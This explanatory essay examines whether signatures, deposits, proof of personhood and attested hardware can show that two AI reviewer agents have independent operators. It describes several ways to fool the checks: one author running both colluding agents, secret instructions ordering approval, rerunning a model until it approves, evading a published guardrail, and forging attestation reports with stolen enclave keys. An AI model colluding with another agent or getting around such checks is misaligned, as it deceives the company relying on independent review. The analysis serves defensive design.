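
Tor, a network for browsing anonymously, has used proofs of common control on a large scale. It sends each user's traffic through a series of relays, many of them run by volunteers, so that no single relay reveals both who the user is and which site they are visiting. An operator with two relays on the same route might be able to match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. Operators with several relays therefore declare them a family, and the user's software avoids putting two relays from the same family on one route.

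Under the system introduced in 2004, two Tor relays belonged to the same family only if each listed the other. Tor developer Nick Mathewson, posting as nickm (2025), explains in *Happy Families* why a claim by one relay wasn't enough. An attacker's relay could have claimed to be related to every relay the attacker did not run. Users' software would then have avoided combining it with any of those relays, leaving only the attacker's other relays to complete the route.

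Mutual lists became unwieldy as families grew. The largest family had about 270 members in 2020 (Mathewson, 2020, *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)*). Each member had to list the 269 others, so that family needed about 72,600 entries. By 2025, family lists took up roughly 85 percent of the space in the relay summaries that users' software downloads.

The current design replaces the lists with a family key. The operator generates one key pair for the whole family and uses its private key to sign a certificate for each relay's own public key. Each relay includes its certificate in the description it publishes of itself, and signs that description with its own key. Because both signatures are required, an operator can't add somebody else's relay without that person's consent. Two relays with certificates signed by the same family key are in the same family.

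In February 2026, the Tor Project's *Tor 0.4.9.5 stable* announced the first stable version with family keys, though operators still had to maintain the old lists for users with older software. Support for the last version that needed the lists ended on 1 June, according to nusenu, who publishes a tool for managing relays. *Computing microdescriptors*, part of the Tor specification, now labels the old lists "obsolete declared family membership" and the new entries "proved family membership".

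"Proved" here means that somebody used the family's private key. In the simplest set-up, which the Tor Project's guide for operators recommends, every relay has a copy of that key. If a copy leaks, an adversary's relay can falsely claim to belong to the family until the operator changes the key.

Joining a family is voluntary. Mathewson describes family declarations as a way for honest operators to say, "I'm not running a Sybil attack", but he acknowledges in the 2020 proposal that hostile operators can choose not to list their families. A relay without a family certificate may therefore belong to a volunteer who runs only one relay or to an attacker who runs fifty.

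The company could adopt the same system and count only one approval from each family of agents. This would help most when operators are honest about their connection. For example, two subsidiaries of one parent could give their agents certificates from one family key, and the company would know to look for another reviewer even if ownership records did not connect the two firms. The system would not catch the package's author, who would leave the certificates out.

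### Three proposals from 2026

Designers of agent systems have recently proposed several ways to do more with signatures. Three are good test cases because each solves a real problem but could easily be mistaken for a check that two agents have independent operators.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system that has been issuing credentials to agents since March 2026. When two agents deal with each other, both sign a record of what happened, and the system calculates a trust score from these records. According to Kroehl, requiring two different keys turns forgery "from cheap identity fabrication into expensive key compromise".

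To fake a signed record of a deal with a particular agent he doesn't run, someone would need that agent's private key, which might be very hard to steal. But he can fake a deal between two agents by signing with two keys of his own, which cost him almost nothing. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an adversary who presents someone else's credentials and one who runs many identities that are each valid. They assume that an adversary can register new identifiers and copy models "at negligible cost".

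Kroehl's system has other defences based on who has endorsed each agent. An agent's score drops if its endorsements come from fewer than three fields of business, and the system groups agents whose endorsers overlap too much. It measures the overlap with a version of the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of endorsers two agents share divided by the number that endorse either one. The threshold is 0.8. If X and Y each have ten endorsers and share nine, the plain coefficient is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, and the system would group them. If they share eight, it is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and they would count as separate. Someone who runs all the endorsers therefore needs only one more, twelve instead of eleven, to avoid the grouping.

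Endorsements are better evidence if they come from agents that the author can't create or persuade, but then the defence depends on whoever decides which endorsers to trust. Kroehl sees a similar problem with labels, and won't rely on an organisation's description of its own type because an adversary "controls for free" what it declares. The same objection applies to keys. Kroehl also says that nobody has tested the thresholds against a determined attacker, and the registry had only dozens of agents and endorsements when he wrote.

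*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), addresses disputes between organisations whose agents do business with each other. At present each side keeps its own log and can edit it, so if they disagree about an order there may be no reliable record of it. Under Mih's proposal, the requesting organisation signs a request that sets out the terms and names the receiving organisation. The receiving organisation checks who is asking and whether the request meets its rules, then signs a record of those checks and of what it did, including any refusal. Finally, each side signs an acknowledgment that it received the other's statement. The two can also register the records with a public log so that outsiders can check them.

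A seller that runs both agents can complete all four steps with itself. The earlier trick of using three invented identities to praise a fourth would produce flawless records under this scheme. Yet Mih expects reputation systems to treat records signed by both sides as their strongest class of evidence.

Mih writes that the draft "inherits, and does not solve, the organizational-identity problem". The draft doesn't let an agent accept an unknown key on first sight as proof of who the other party is. Each key must come with a credential that leads back to an authority that the relying party accepts and that is independent of both parties' systems. The draft leaves the choice of authority to others. With such credentials, someone would need two organisations to stage a deal, not just two keys. That is harder, though someone who can register two companies might still manage it.

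*The Agent Record* (2026), another IETF draft, proposes a permanent log for each agent. A registry records events in the log, and outside witnesses countersign it so that the registry cannot rewrite it undetected. The registry behind the draft serves more than 600 agents. Two of the draft's rules concern what a signature can prove.

The draft requires the registry to record who holds each key. Entries include the agent itself, a platform, a household, a hardware device, and a group in which a minimum number of members must cooperate to sign. Software that checks a signature must show this custody disclosure next to the result. If X's key is "platform_held", the company learns that the hosting platform may be able to sign as X, which is useful to know when the platform also wrote the package under review. However, the draft gives no way to check that a disclosure is true. Even a true disclosure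 describes only one key, so an author who holds both X's and Y's keys can accurately enter "self_held" for each.

The draft's other rule concerns where the checking software gets its keys. An agent can export its history as a file, called a dossier, which carries the registry's signature. A forger could invent a history, generate a key pair, sign the history as if he were the registry, and put the public key in the same file. Every signature would check out because, as in the one-controller argument, one person would be acting as both the agent and the registry. The software must therefore report "unanchored" unless it got at least one of the keys it used through a channel that the file's maker did not control.

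This mistake is easy to make. Two outside reviewers examined the project's own checking software within a day of each other, and each found a different place where it tested a signature against a key supplied in the file. The developers then found the same fault in the default command in their instructions.

These checks do slow some fraud. The witnessed log fixes the time of each entry to within about five minutes, so the author can't create Y today and give it a two-year history. He would have to start Y two years in advance, or buy or rent an older agent's key. But if he started both X and Y early, the registry would hold two authentic histories, the witnesses would countersign both, and the company could get the highest rating for each dossier without learning that one person had run both agents from the beginning.

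## Tests based on resources, deposits and unique persons

The company could try to make a second identity harder to obtain by requiring each agent to supply something that one person would struggle to provide twice, such as computing power, money or a living human being. The one-controller argument does not rule out tests of this kind, because it assumes that a second identity requires no additional resources.

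### Douceur's model

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard analysis of these tests, describes a network whose participants can communicate only by broadcasting messages to everyone. Each honest participant follows the rules and presents one identity, which can be as simple as the hash of a public key. Dishonest participants can do anything their resources permit, including presenting several identities. One honest participant, like the company, must decide which identities to accept.

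Douceur's model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network or forge a signature. An attack that works under these assumptions should therefore also work in harsher conditions. The model leaves out direct cables between participants, because a cable would itself identify who is at the other end.

He argues that without a trusted authority, two participants can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something a single participant could not do. He gives three examples.

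- **Computing.** The company sends each agent a different random number y. The agent must find two values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zeros, counted in binary digits. The only known way is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the average work. Checking an answer takes a single hash.
- **Storage.** The company sends each agent a large block of random data, which nobody can compress. It keeps a few small excerpts and later asks for them back.
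- **Communication.** The company broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval, so a participant with a slow connection can send only a few.

Four short lemmas show how far such tests can go. In Lemma 1, ρ is the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest participant who must be able to pass. The attacker can present

g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. Someone with 5.7 times the minimum can present five, because five minimal participants could do so and the attacker has at least as much as all five together. In theory, the tests listed above can hold the attacker to that number.

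The tests must be simultaneous (Lemma 2). If the company tests X on Monday and Y on Tuesday, the author can use the same machine for both, and could add another identity every day without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the company can force the author to keep every block by repeatedly asking for excerpts. But the test works only if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves an honest reviewer little room for anything else.

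The other two lemmas cover vouching, where the company accepts a newcomer once q accepted identities have vouched for it. Let |F| be the number of attackers and R their combined resources, in multiples of the minimum. By Lemma 3, they can introduce any number of false identities if

|F| ≥ q  or  R ≥ q + |F|

Either condition is enough to get q identities accepted, which can then vouch for all the rest. The extra |F| covers what each attacker loses to rounding down. If the company requires two vouchers, the author can succeed with one friend, or alone with three times the minimum resources.

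Lemma 4 concerns honest participants who test newcomers at different times. If there are |C| of them, even an attacker with the minimum resources can present

g = ⌊|C| ÷ q⌋

identities. Suppose six established reviewers each test newcomers on a day of their choice, and the company requires two vouchers. The author can use one laptop to pass two reviewers' tests as X, two others' as Y and the last two's as Z. All three identities then have two honest vouchers.

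If all the reviewers test at once, an honest newcomer may receive several puzzles. Douceur shows that the newcomer can merge them and solve them together. The author could merge X's and Y's puzzles too, but both answers would then contain the same string, which the company can check for.

### Why Douceur wants a central authority

Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Such a system therefore needs a central authority to establish that different identities belong to different participants.

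The authority may be easy to overlook. One storage network that Douceur mentions identifies computers by their internet addresses, so it relies on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. Another system uses keys built into hardware, so it relies on the hardware's supplier. A change made for unrelated reasons can undermine this reliance. In Douceur's example, a privacy feature proposed for a newer version of the internet's addressing system would have removed much of the central control that the storage network relied on.

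In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin reviewed 90 papers and agreed with Douceur that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely. They noted, however, that Douceur offers no way for the certifying authority to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, they wrote, somebody has to check this manually or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

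### One extra identity is enough

The company can easily meet two of Douceur's conditions. It has only two agents to test, so it can test both at once, and it doesn't need anyone to vouch for them. The remaining condition is nearly equal resources.

Suppose the company sends X and Y a hundred small puzzles each, so that luck averages out, and allows 60 seconds. An honest reviewer's ordinary laptop solves one set in 40 seconds. If the author has an equally fast laptop, he needs 80 seconds to solve both sets, so he fails. To pass, he needs a machine that solves a set in 30 seconds. That is twice as fast as the slowest machine that can pass with one set, but only a third faster than the honest reviewer's laptop.

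If the author has a workstation that solves a set in 5 seconds, he can present ⌊60 ÷ 5⌋ = 12 identities. The company could limit the workstation to ⌊9 ÷ 5⌋ = 1 identity by cutting the time limit to 9 seconds, but then it would reject the honest reviewer with the laptop. The author could also get around the new limit by renting a second workstation for a minute, probably for a few cents.

In a vote among a thousand identities, the author's twelve would have 1.2 percent of the votes, and keeping his share that small may be enough for the organisers. In a pair, he needs only one identity besides his own to control every vote. Levine and colleagues make the same point about Tor, where two identities are enough to attack a user's anonymity. Nearly every independent pair would pass the company's test, but so would nearly every determined author, so a pass hardly changes the odds that X and Y are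 independent.

### Deposits

The company could ask for money instead of computing power. Suppose X and Y must each leave $1,000 with a neutral holder for 30 days. As with the puzzles, the two deposits must be held at the same time, because otherwise the author could get X's money back and use it for Y.

If the holder always returns the money, the second deposit costs the author only what he could have earned with it in the meantime. At 8 percent a year, that is

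$1,000 × 0.08 × 30 ÷ 365 = $6.58

If getting the malicious package installed is worth $5,000 to the attacker, he will willingly give up the earnings on his deposit. For the lost earnings alone to exceed $5,000, the deposit would have to be about $760,000, and honest reviewers would have to deposit the same amount.

The result changes if the author might lose the deposit. Let D be the deposit, G his gain from the false second review, k the cost of capital over the holding period as a share of the deposit (0.0066 here), and p the chance that he forfeits the money. His expected cost is D × (k + p), so the deposit deters him if

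D > G ÷ (k + p)

| Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit needed to deter a gain of $5,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | $760,000 |
| 1% | $302,000 |
| 5% | $88,000 |
| 20% | $24,000 |
| 50% | $9,900 |

These figures count only the second deposit. If the author stands to lose both, each can be half as large.

The chance of forfeiture depends on the rule and on whoever applies it. Suppose the holder keeps the money only if X and Y prove to be under common control. Honest reviewers then risk little, but the author doesn't risk much either, because the holder needs the same evidence that the company lacks.

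A reviewer could instead forfeit the deposit for approving a package that turns out to be malicious. This is easier to judge, and it puts the author's money at risk however well he hides his link to the reviewer. But it also punishes honest mistakes. If one package in a hundred is malicious, a careful reviewer misses one in ten of those, and half of the misses come to light, a reviewer with a $9,900 deposit loses about $5 per review on average. The author can also avoid the penalty by writing code that does nothing until the 31st day, when he has his deposit back.

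A deposit of this kind can make an approval believable whoever runs X and Y, if a false approval would cost more than anyone could gain from it. Even a large deposit doesn't show that X and Y have different operators. The company also has to trust the deposit's holder to judge fairly, and it has to estimate the author's gain, which it may not be able to do.

A nonrefundable fee is simpler than a deposit. Levine and colleagues found that recurring fees deter Sybil attacks better than a single payment, because in many applications the cost of an attack then rises with the number of participants. That effect is small with only two participants, though a recurring fee does make it more expensive to keep Y running for years before using it. They also cite research on projects that distribute calculations to strangers, where paying well for correct answers and auditing a few worked better than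 giving several participants the same task and rewarding the majority. A company that can afford to inspect some packages itself might do the same and depend less on a second reviewer.

### Separate copies and separate places

Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017) extended the storage test in *Proof of Replication*. A customer might pay three servers to keep three copies of a file when the servers are actually one machine under three names, storing a single copy. To prevent this, each server must store a version encoded with a different key, using a deliberately slow method. If an honest server can respond to a query about its version in 0.2 seconds and encoding takes 20 seconds, a cheating operator who re-creates the missing versions on demand will respond much too late.

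Under their definition, a Sybil attack succeeds only if the attacker stores fewer copies than promised. A single owner who stores all three copies under three names passes, and the customer gets the copies they paid for. *PoReps* (2018) adds that the proof shows the server is using the space but "fundamentally cannot guarantee" redundant storage, so the customer also has to assume that the server gains nothing by arranging the data differently. X and Y could use the method to show that each sets aside space for its own copy of a large model, but a single operator running both could pass the same test with a bigger disk.

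Location tests rely on the speed of light. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if X answers a computer in London within a millisecond, the answer came from no more than 150 kilometres away. If Y answers a computer in Tokyo just as quickly at the same moment, the company knows that two machines are involved. The agents themselves may run elsewhere, because a small program with a copy of an agent's key could answer for it. A single operator could also rent a server in each city.

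Proving an exact position is harder. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) studied systems in which several verifiers exchange messages with someone who claims to be at a certain spot. A group of attackers with a machine near each verifier can intercept the messages, share them and send the replies that a person at that spot would have sent. Ordinary messages can't prevent this unless the attackers are limited in some further way, such as in how much of a very large transmission they can retrieve. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method using quantum messages is secure either if the attackers can share unlimited entanglement, a quantum connection between distant particles.

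Mobile networks allow a cruder check, because identities that share one phone always move together. Levine and colleagues note that someone with several phones can avoid this check.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood methods aim to give each person no more than one credential, so that an operator can't get more by buying more computers. Some use meetings held in many places at once, since a person can attend only one. This satisfies Lemma 2 without any equipment. Idena, a blockchain project, has its members around the world solve picture puzzles in the same two-minute window, which works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles for them.

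The best-known system for proving that someone is a unique person is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns the scan into a code, and the system checks that nobody has registered that iris before. The person can then prove to a website that they are registered and unique without giving a name. A company relying on this proof would have to trust that the Orbs scan only living eyes and that the registry rejects duplicates.

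In March 2026, World extended this to agents with a toolkit called AgentKit. It builds on x402, a standard that lets agents make small payments to websites. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that payments alone were not enough because one operator can run many agents that each pay a little. With AgentKit, a person can lend their World ID to several agents, and a website can recognise that the same person is behind them. If the author registered both X and Y with his own World ID, the company could find out that he was behind both, which it could not have learned from any of the puzzles, deposits or location tests.

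Other products tie an agent to a person but don't show how many different people are behind a group of agents. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports on Token's fingerprint authentication for agents. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* describes ZeroSentinel, which links an agent's important actions to a verified human decision-maker. *AI Identity* covers credentials that bind an agent to a human or organisational owner. These tools help establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. But one person could authorise both X and Y with the same finger, and the company would notice only if the issuer checked for duplicates and let the company compare the two.

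**Two employees of one firm.** Suppose the author's firm tells two of its employees to register one agent each. Both employees are real, unique people with valid credentials, so X and Y pass, although the firm directs both. By Lemma 1, a firm can present as many identities as it has willing staff, rather than the one available to a person acting alone. The test can also fail honest operators. If two unrelated firms hire the same freelancer to set up their agents, and the freelancer uses one World ID for both, X and Y will appear to share an operator.

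The author can also pay a stranger with a World ID to authorise Y. Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, compares this kind of authorisation to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. People can give a power of attorney to someone they barely know. In a later version, described in Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*, the user connects their proof of human, generates an API key and links the agent. These steps don't seem to establish that the user also writes the agent's instructions. A proof of complete knowledge, the countermeasure to rented keys, wouldn't help, because the lender can keep the key and still approve the author's agent.

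Lenders do take a risk. Websites can block a user who acts in bad faith, and someone who can never get another World ID may want a good price for lending it. A second person might also refuse, or later reveal the arrangement. A website could raise the price further by requiring a new scan for every review, so that the author couldn't rent the credential once and use it for years. This wouldn't stop an author whose friend follows orders and turns up for every scan. World appears to be developing some of the tools needed for repeated scans. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports on a product for banks that combines agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

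The test is also limited by how many people have a World ID. World "has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). If one honest reviewer in ten had a World ID, only about one honest pair in a hundred could take the test, since both reviewers need one.

### Why agent identity remains an open problem

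*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists Sybil-resistant agent identity as one of nine open problems. It reviews 70 proposed and finished Ethereum standards. One of these, ERC-8126, lets agents register and prove facts about themselves while keeping the details private. The survey rates it as the best mechanism available for unique identity, but gives its critical gap as "No Sybil resistance", because one operator can register many agents.

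They argue that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents because an agent has no body to scan and its operator can copy its abilities at almost no cost. Designers would first have to decide what makes an agent unique, then enforce that definition without putting all their trust in a single registrar. Ramil and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no deterministic method can tell one agent from thousands of others with the same structure.

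Part of this problem doesn't arise for the company, because it doesn't need to decide whether X and Y are one agent or two. It only wants to know about their operators, and a certifier can examine those people or organisations. The harder part remains, because a credential for a person doesn't show who gives that person orders.

Xia and colleagues suggest three possible bases for a solution: model fingerprints, staked collateral and operator attestations. The company couldn't identify the operators from model fingerprints, because rival firms can share a model and one author can use two. Staked collateral has the same limits as any deposit. Operator attestations are statements about who runs an agent, which is what the company wants to know, but their value depends on who makes them and how that party found out.

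## Keys and agents inside attested hardware

Some processors can use a key certified by their manufacturer to sign a report on the program they are running. This is called remote attestation. X and Y couldn't produce such a report on their own, so one assumption behind the one-controller argument no longer holds. The company can learn a good deal from the report about the software behind each agent, but very little about who chose it.

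### How remote attestation works

Engineers call the protected part of a chip a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses there and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the operating system. On recent Intel server processors, the enclave can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of signatures these processors use. For agent X, the check would go roughly as follows.

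1. Intel keeps a root private key. The company gets the matching public key from Intel beforehand, much as a browser comes with the keys of the certifiers it accepts.
2. Intel issues a certificate for each processor. The certificate covers a key that the processor derives from a secret built into it.
3. When X's program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
4. The program generates X's key pair inside the enclave.
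5. The company sends X a new random number, the challenge.
6. The program hashes the challenge together with X's public key and puts the result in a 64-byte field that the report reserves for the program's own use. Intel's signing software on the machine adds the measurement and signs the report with a key that the processor's certificate supports.
7. The company follows the signatures back to Intel's root key. It also compares the measurement with one computed from the program's published source code, and checks the 64-byte field against its own challenge.

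Intel runs an online service for step 7. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes what a checker can fetch from it, including processor certificates and lists of revoked certificates.

If everything matches, a genuine Intel processor ran exactly that program after the company sent its challenge, and the program could use X's private key. If the source code contains no way to export the key, nobody else, including X's operator, has a copy. The company couldn't learn this from an ordinary signature. It has to trust Intel to certify only genuine processors, and it needs somebody competent to read the source code.

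A single processor can run several protected virtual machines, so the author could run both X and Y on one server and send two valid reports. The company can detect this because, according to Rezabek and colleagues, each report contains an identifier unique to the processor. If the identifiers differ, X and Y run on separate processors. Agents with the same identifier share a machine but may still have different operators, because a cloud provider may put two customers on one server.

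The company should ask for both reports at the same moment, because Douceur's requirement that tests be simultaneous applies to chips as well as puzzles. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a newer Intel identifier changes whenever the owner resets the machine to factory settings. (Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses protected hardware.) Someone could therefore get a report for X, reset the machine, and get a report for Y that seems to come from a different machine.

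### The key-separation argument

It is tempting to reason from separate chips to separate operators:

1. X's program generated X's key inside one chip, and Y's program generated Y's key inside another.
2. Neither key can leave its chip.
3. Only the measured program on each chip can use the key there.
4. Therefore no person holds both keys.
5. Therefore X and Y have different operators.

The first four statements can be true while the fifth is false. An operator can set an agent's instructions, and change or stop it, without holding its key. In this design no person holds either key, so if holding the key made someone the operator, X and Y would have no operators.

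The package's author can rent both machines, write both agents' instructions, and switch off either agent at any time. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an attested agent on an Amazon machine that cost $0.192 an hour. At that price, the package's author could rent two machines for an hour for less than 40 cents. Pairs under common control would pass the company's check nearly as often as independent pairs, so the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1.

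The author can also keep the right to update both agents. If a key can never leave its program, X loses its identity with every new version, so a developer may let the old version pass its key to a new one that the developer has signed. Whoever can sign updates can then replace a careful reviewer with a program that approves everything. The source code shows which public key authorises updates. If X's and Y's programs both accept updates from the same key, the company has good evidence of common control. Common control is still possible if the keys differ, because the author may hold both.

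### Programs that take no orders

Attestation is more useful for limiting what an operator can do, whoever the operator is. Suppose X runs a published reviewing program that contains all its own instructions, accepts only a package and a challenge, and can't receive updates. Even if the package's author owns the machine, he can't tell X to approve the package.

Common control could be much less harmful if both agents run fixed programs, because the worst a controller can do should then be closer to making Y honestly repeat X's opinion. In the earlier calculation, a small chance of honest repetition did far less damage than an equal chance of a controller who always approves.

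Nous Research, an AI company, worked with a team from Teleport and Flashbots on TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on Twitter and that its developers could not direct after launch. Normally, a developer who has an agent's password can write posts himself, and readers can't tell. To prevent this, the developers gave an email account and a Twitter account to a program in an enclave. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that it generated itself. It then did the same with the Twitter account, linked it to the email account, and removed any phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It obtained an attestation report containing the Twitter account's name only after finishing these steps. Anyone who compared the report with the published source code could conclude that the developers had locked themselves out of the accounts.

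They had not done so permanently, because seven days after launch the program would release the passwords to its administrator so that he could recover the account. The signature on the original report would still be valid after that, even though the report would no longer describe who could post. The administrator could also turn off the machine at any time. The language model ran outside the enclave, so the developers had to trust OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various models, to return the model's actual output.

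The same team could have launched fifty of these agents, each with its own account and a valid report. The reports would have shown readers that nobody was dictating the posts, but not that one team had set up all fifty agents.

Operators may not want to publish their agents' instructions, because good instructions may be what they are selling. Jin and colleagues designed their system to keep the developer's agent secret. The measured part of the software includes a published guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does and says, and the agent is loaded afterwards. Each attestation report contains a hash of the agent's answer and can also cover the user's request, so the user can confirm that the guardrail was running when the agent produced that answer.

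They tried the system on an OpenClaw agent. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, then a random byte of the report, then the answer shown to the user, and verification failed each time. The protected version was about 34 percent slower on average, and each report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent.

These tests covered tampering with the guardrail, but an author who runs X and Y doesn't need to tamper with it. He can put the order to approve his package in the secret part. Both agents would still run behind the genuine guardrail, and both reports would be valid. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study a published guardrail and find answers that get past it. They also warn that a secret agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether, and suggest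 limiting the secret part to text that the machine cannot execute. They say nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

A completely public reviewer has a similar weakness. The author can run a copy at home, submit his malicious package to it, and revise the code until the copy approves it. X and Y will then approve it too, without anyone ordering them to.

If the program and everything it uses are public, the company can run the program on its own computer and needs neither X nor Y. The company gains most from an outside reviewer who contributes something private, such as a database of known malware or a specially trained model, but any private contribution could contain an order to approve a package. As a compromise, each operator could publish a hash of its private instructions before the package exists, and the measured program could refuse any others. The operator then couldn't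 name that package in its instructions, but could still tell the program to approve everything from the package's author.

### When the model runs elsewhere

Many agents are fairly simple programs that send requests to a model company's servers. Every answer passes through the operator's machine, so the operator can change a rejection into an approval. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The paper's framework, VET, is meant to let outsiders authenticate an agent's output even if the operator is malicious.

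Each agent has a published identity document that lists its model and tools and states how to check the output of each. The hash of this document is the agent's ID. For a model on a remote server, the preferred check is a notarised record of the internet connection. The agent's machine and a separate notary service jointly carry out the encrypted exchange with the server, and neither can complete it alone. Only the agent's machine can read the conversation. The notary signs a value that fixes the conversation's contents, and the operator can later reveal all or part of it to someone else, who checks it against the notary's signature.

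In the tests, a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 2.2 seconds directly and 3.3 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation it took 7.3 seconds, because each request includes all the earlier messages. Relaying the call through an enclave took 2.3 seconds, but the enclave then has to read the conversation and keep it secret. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that used enclaves for public market prices and a notary for the model's decisions. It averaged 5.8 seconds per authenticated decision. A reviewer of software packages could easily tolerate such delays.

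The company could use VET to confirm that a review came from the named model. It would also have to insist on seeing the instructions, because VET lets an operator hide parts of a request, such as passwords and proprietary prompts, and the hidden part might tell the model to write a favourable review.

Even with everything visible, the operator can ask more than once. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's operator can hold back outputs and choose which to disclose, and that their design does not stop anyone from presenting old proofs again. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves an unsound package 20 percent of the time and its errors vary at random from one run to the next. If the author can run X ten times and show only an approval, he succeeds with probability

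1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If he does the same with Y, the chance of two false approvals rises from 4 percent to about 80 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because Bara found that a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it reads the same document. If the model runs inside the enclave, the program could take its random numbers from the company's challenge, so that rerunning it would give the same answer. A remote model service may not allow that.

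VET also depends on the notary. If the author obtained the notary's signing key, he could produce records of conversations that never happened. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's job among several organisations or running it in an enclave, which made a 32-message session about 12 percent slower in their tests.

An agent's ID under VET identifies its configuration, so the company can't count operators by counting IDs. Because the sample document includes the agent's name, an operator can get a second ID by changing the name. Two strangers who adopt the same document will have the same ID.

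### Keys that other people can use

An enclave can also hold a key that its owner rents out under fixed limits, which Austgen and colleagues call "key encumbrance". *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar et al., 2023) introduced the countermeasure, the proof of complete knowledge, and describes two ways to provide one. In the first, an enclave attests that it has given its owner the whole key in readable form. In the second, the owner has to produce a large number of hashes involving the key in a short time, using a chip made for cryptocurrency mining, which computes hashes extremely fast and can do little else. An enclave running on an ordinary processor would be too slow, so somebody must have loaded the key into the mining chip, where its owner could read it.

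Stefan Dziembowski, Sebastian Faust and Tomasz Lizurej developed a related theory in *Individual Cryptography* (2023). Several people can each hold part of a key and sign jointly without any of them seeing the whole key. Computing hashes jointly is very slow, so requiring many hashes in a short time can show that a single machine knows the whole key.

*DAO Decentralization* suggests that an application could require a proof of complete knowledge for every public key used to request access, and that the protected hardware in mobile phones may soon make such proofs easy to produce.

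The company could not apply this rule to the attested agents described above. Their keys never leave the enclave, so nobody has complete knowledge of them. A company that accepts attested agents has to check their source code for lending instead, such as a function that signs reviews written by someone else.

Neither approach reveals whether one operator controls both agents. Kelkar and co-authors designed their method to detect restrictions on a key's use, and someone who generates two keys on his laptop has not restricted how either can be used.

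### Physical attacks on the chips

Everything so far depends on X's operator being unable to break into the enclave. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can break in for under $1,000.

| Attack | Announced | Target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the newer type | About 15 minutes |

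The table follows *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, although an article that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". Both attacks can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. In one demonstration, the TEE.fail researchers signed an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and the standard checking software gave it the highest trust level. According to The Hacker News (2025), they could also use stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors, making an unprotected workload appear protected.

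With a stolen key, the author could write X's approval himself and attach a false report that X was running the fixed public reviewer. The company would lose the one real benefit attestation gave it. In the earlier example, a successful fraud was worth $5,000 to the author, so he could afford the equipment, but he would also need a suitable server and some skill. To show two different processor identifiers, he might need to extract keys from two processors.

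Intel's announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel and AMD both maintain that their technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD plans no firmware update. According to the Ritual author, Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a software update, so affected machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

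Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud provider and fears a software break-in, because guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the machine. It doesn't help the company that receives reviews from X and Y, because the suspect there is the operator, who may own the server, keep it in his office and work on it for as long as he likes.

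The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received the secret its encryption depended on. They recommended that networks relying on attestation stop trusting unknown participants on that basis alone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response either already had another control on who could join or added one afterwards.

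### Tying a chip to a data centre

One way to limit these attacks is to accept reports only from machines in a data centre where the operator can't tamper with them. An ordinary Intel report doesn't show whether a machine is in such a data centre. The Ritual author points out that he could run Google's published start-up software on a machine in his basement and get a report that looked as if it came from Google's cloud. His survey found that hosting companies differ widely in who, if anyone, vouches for a machine's location.

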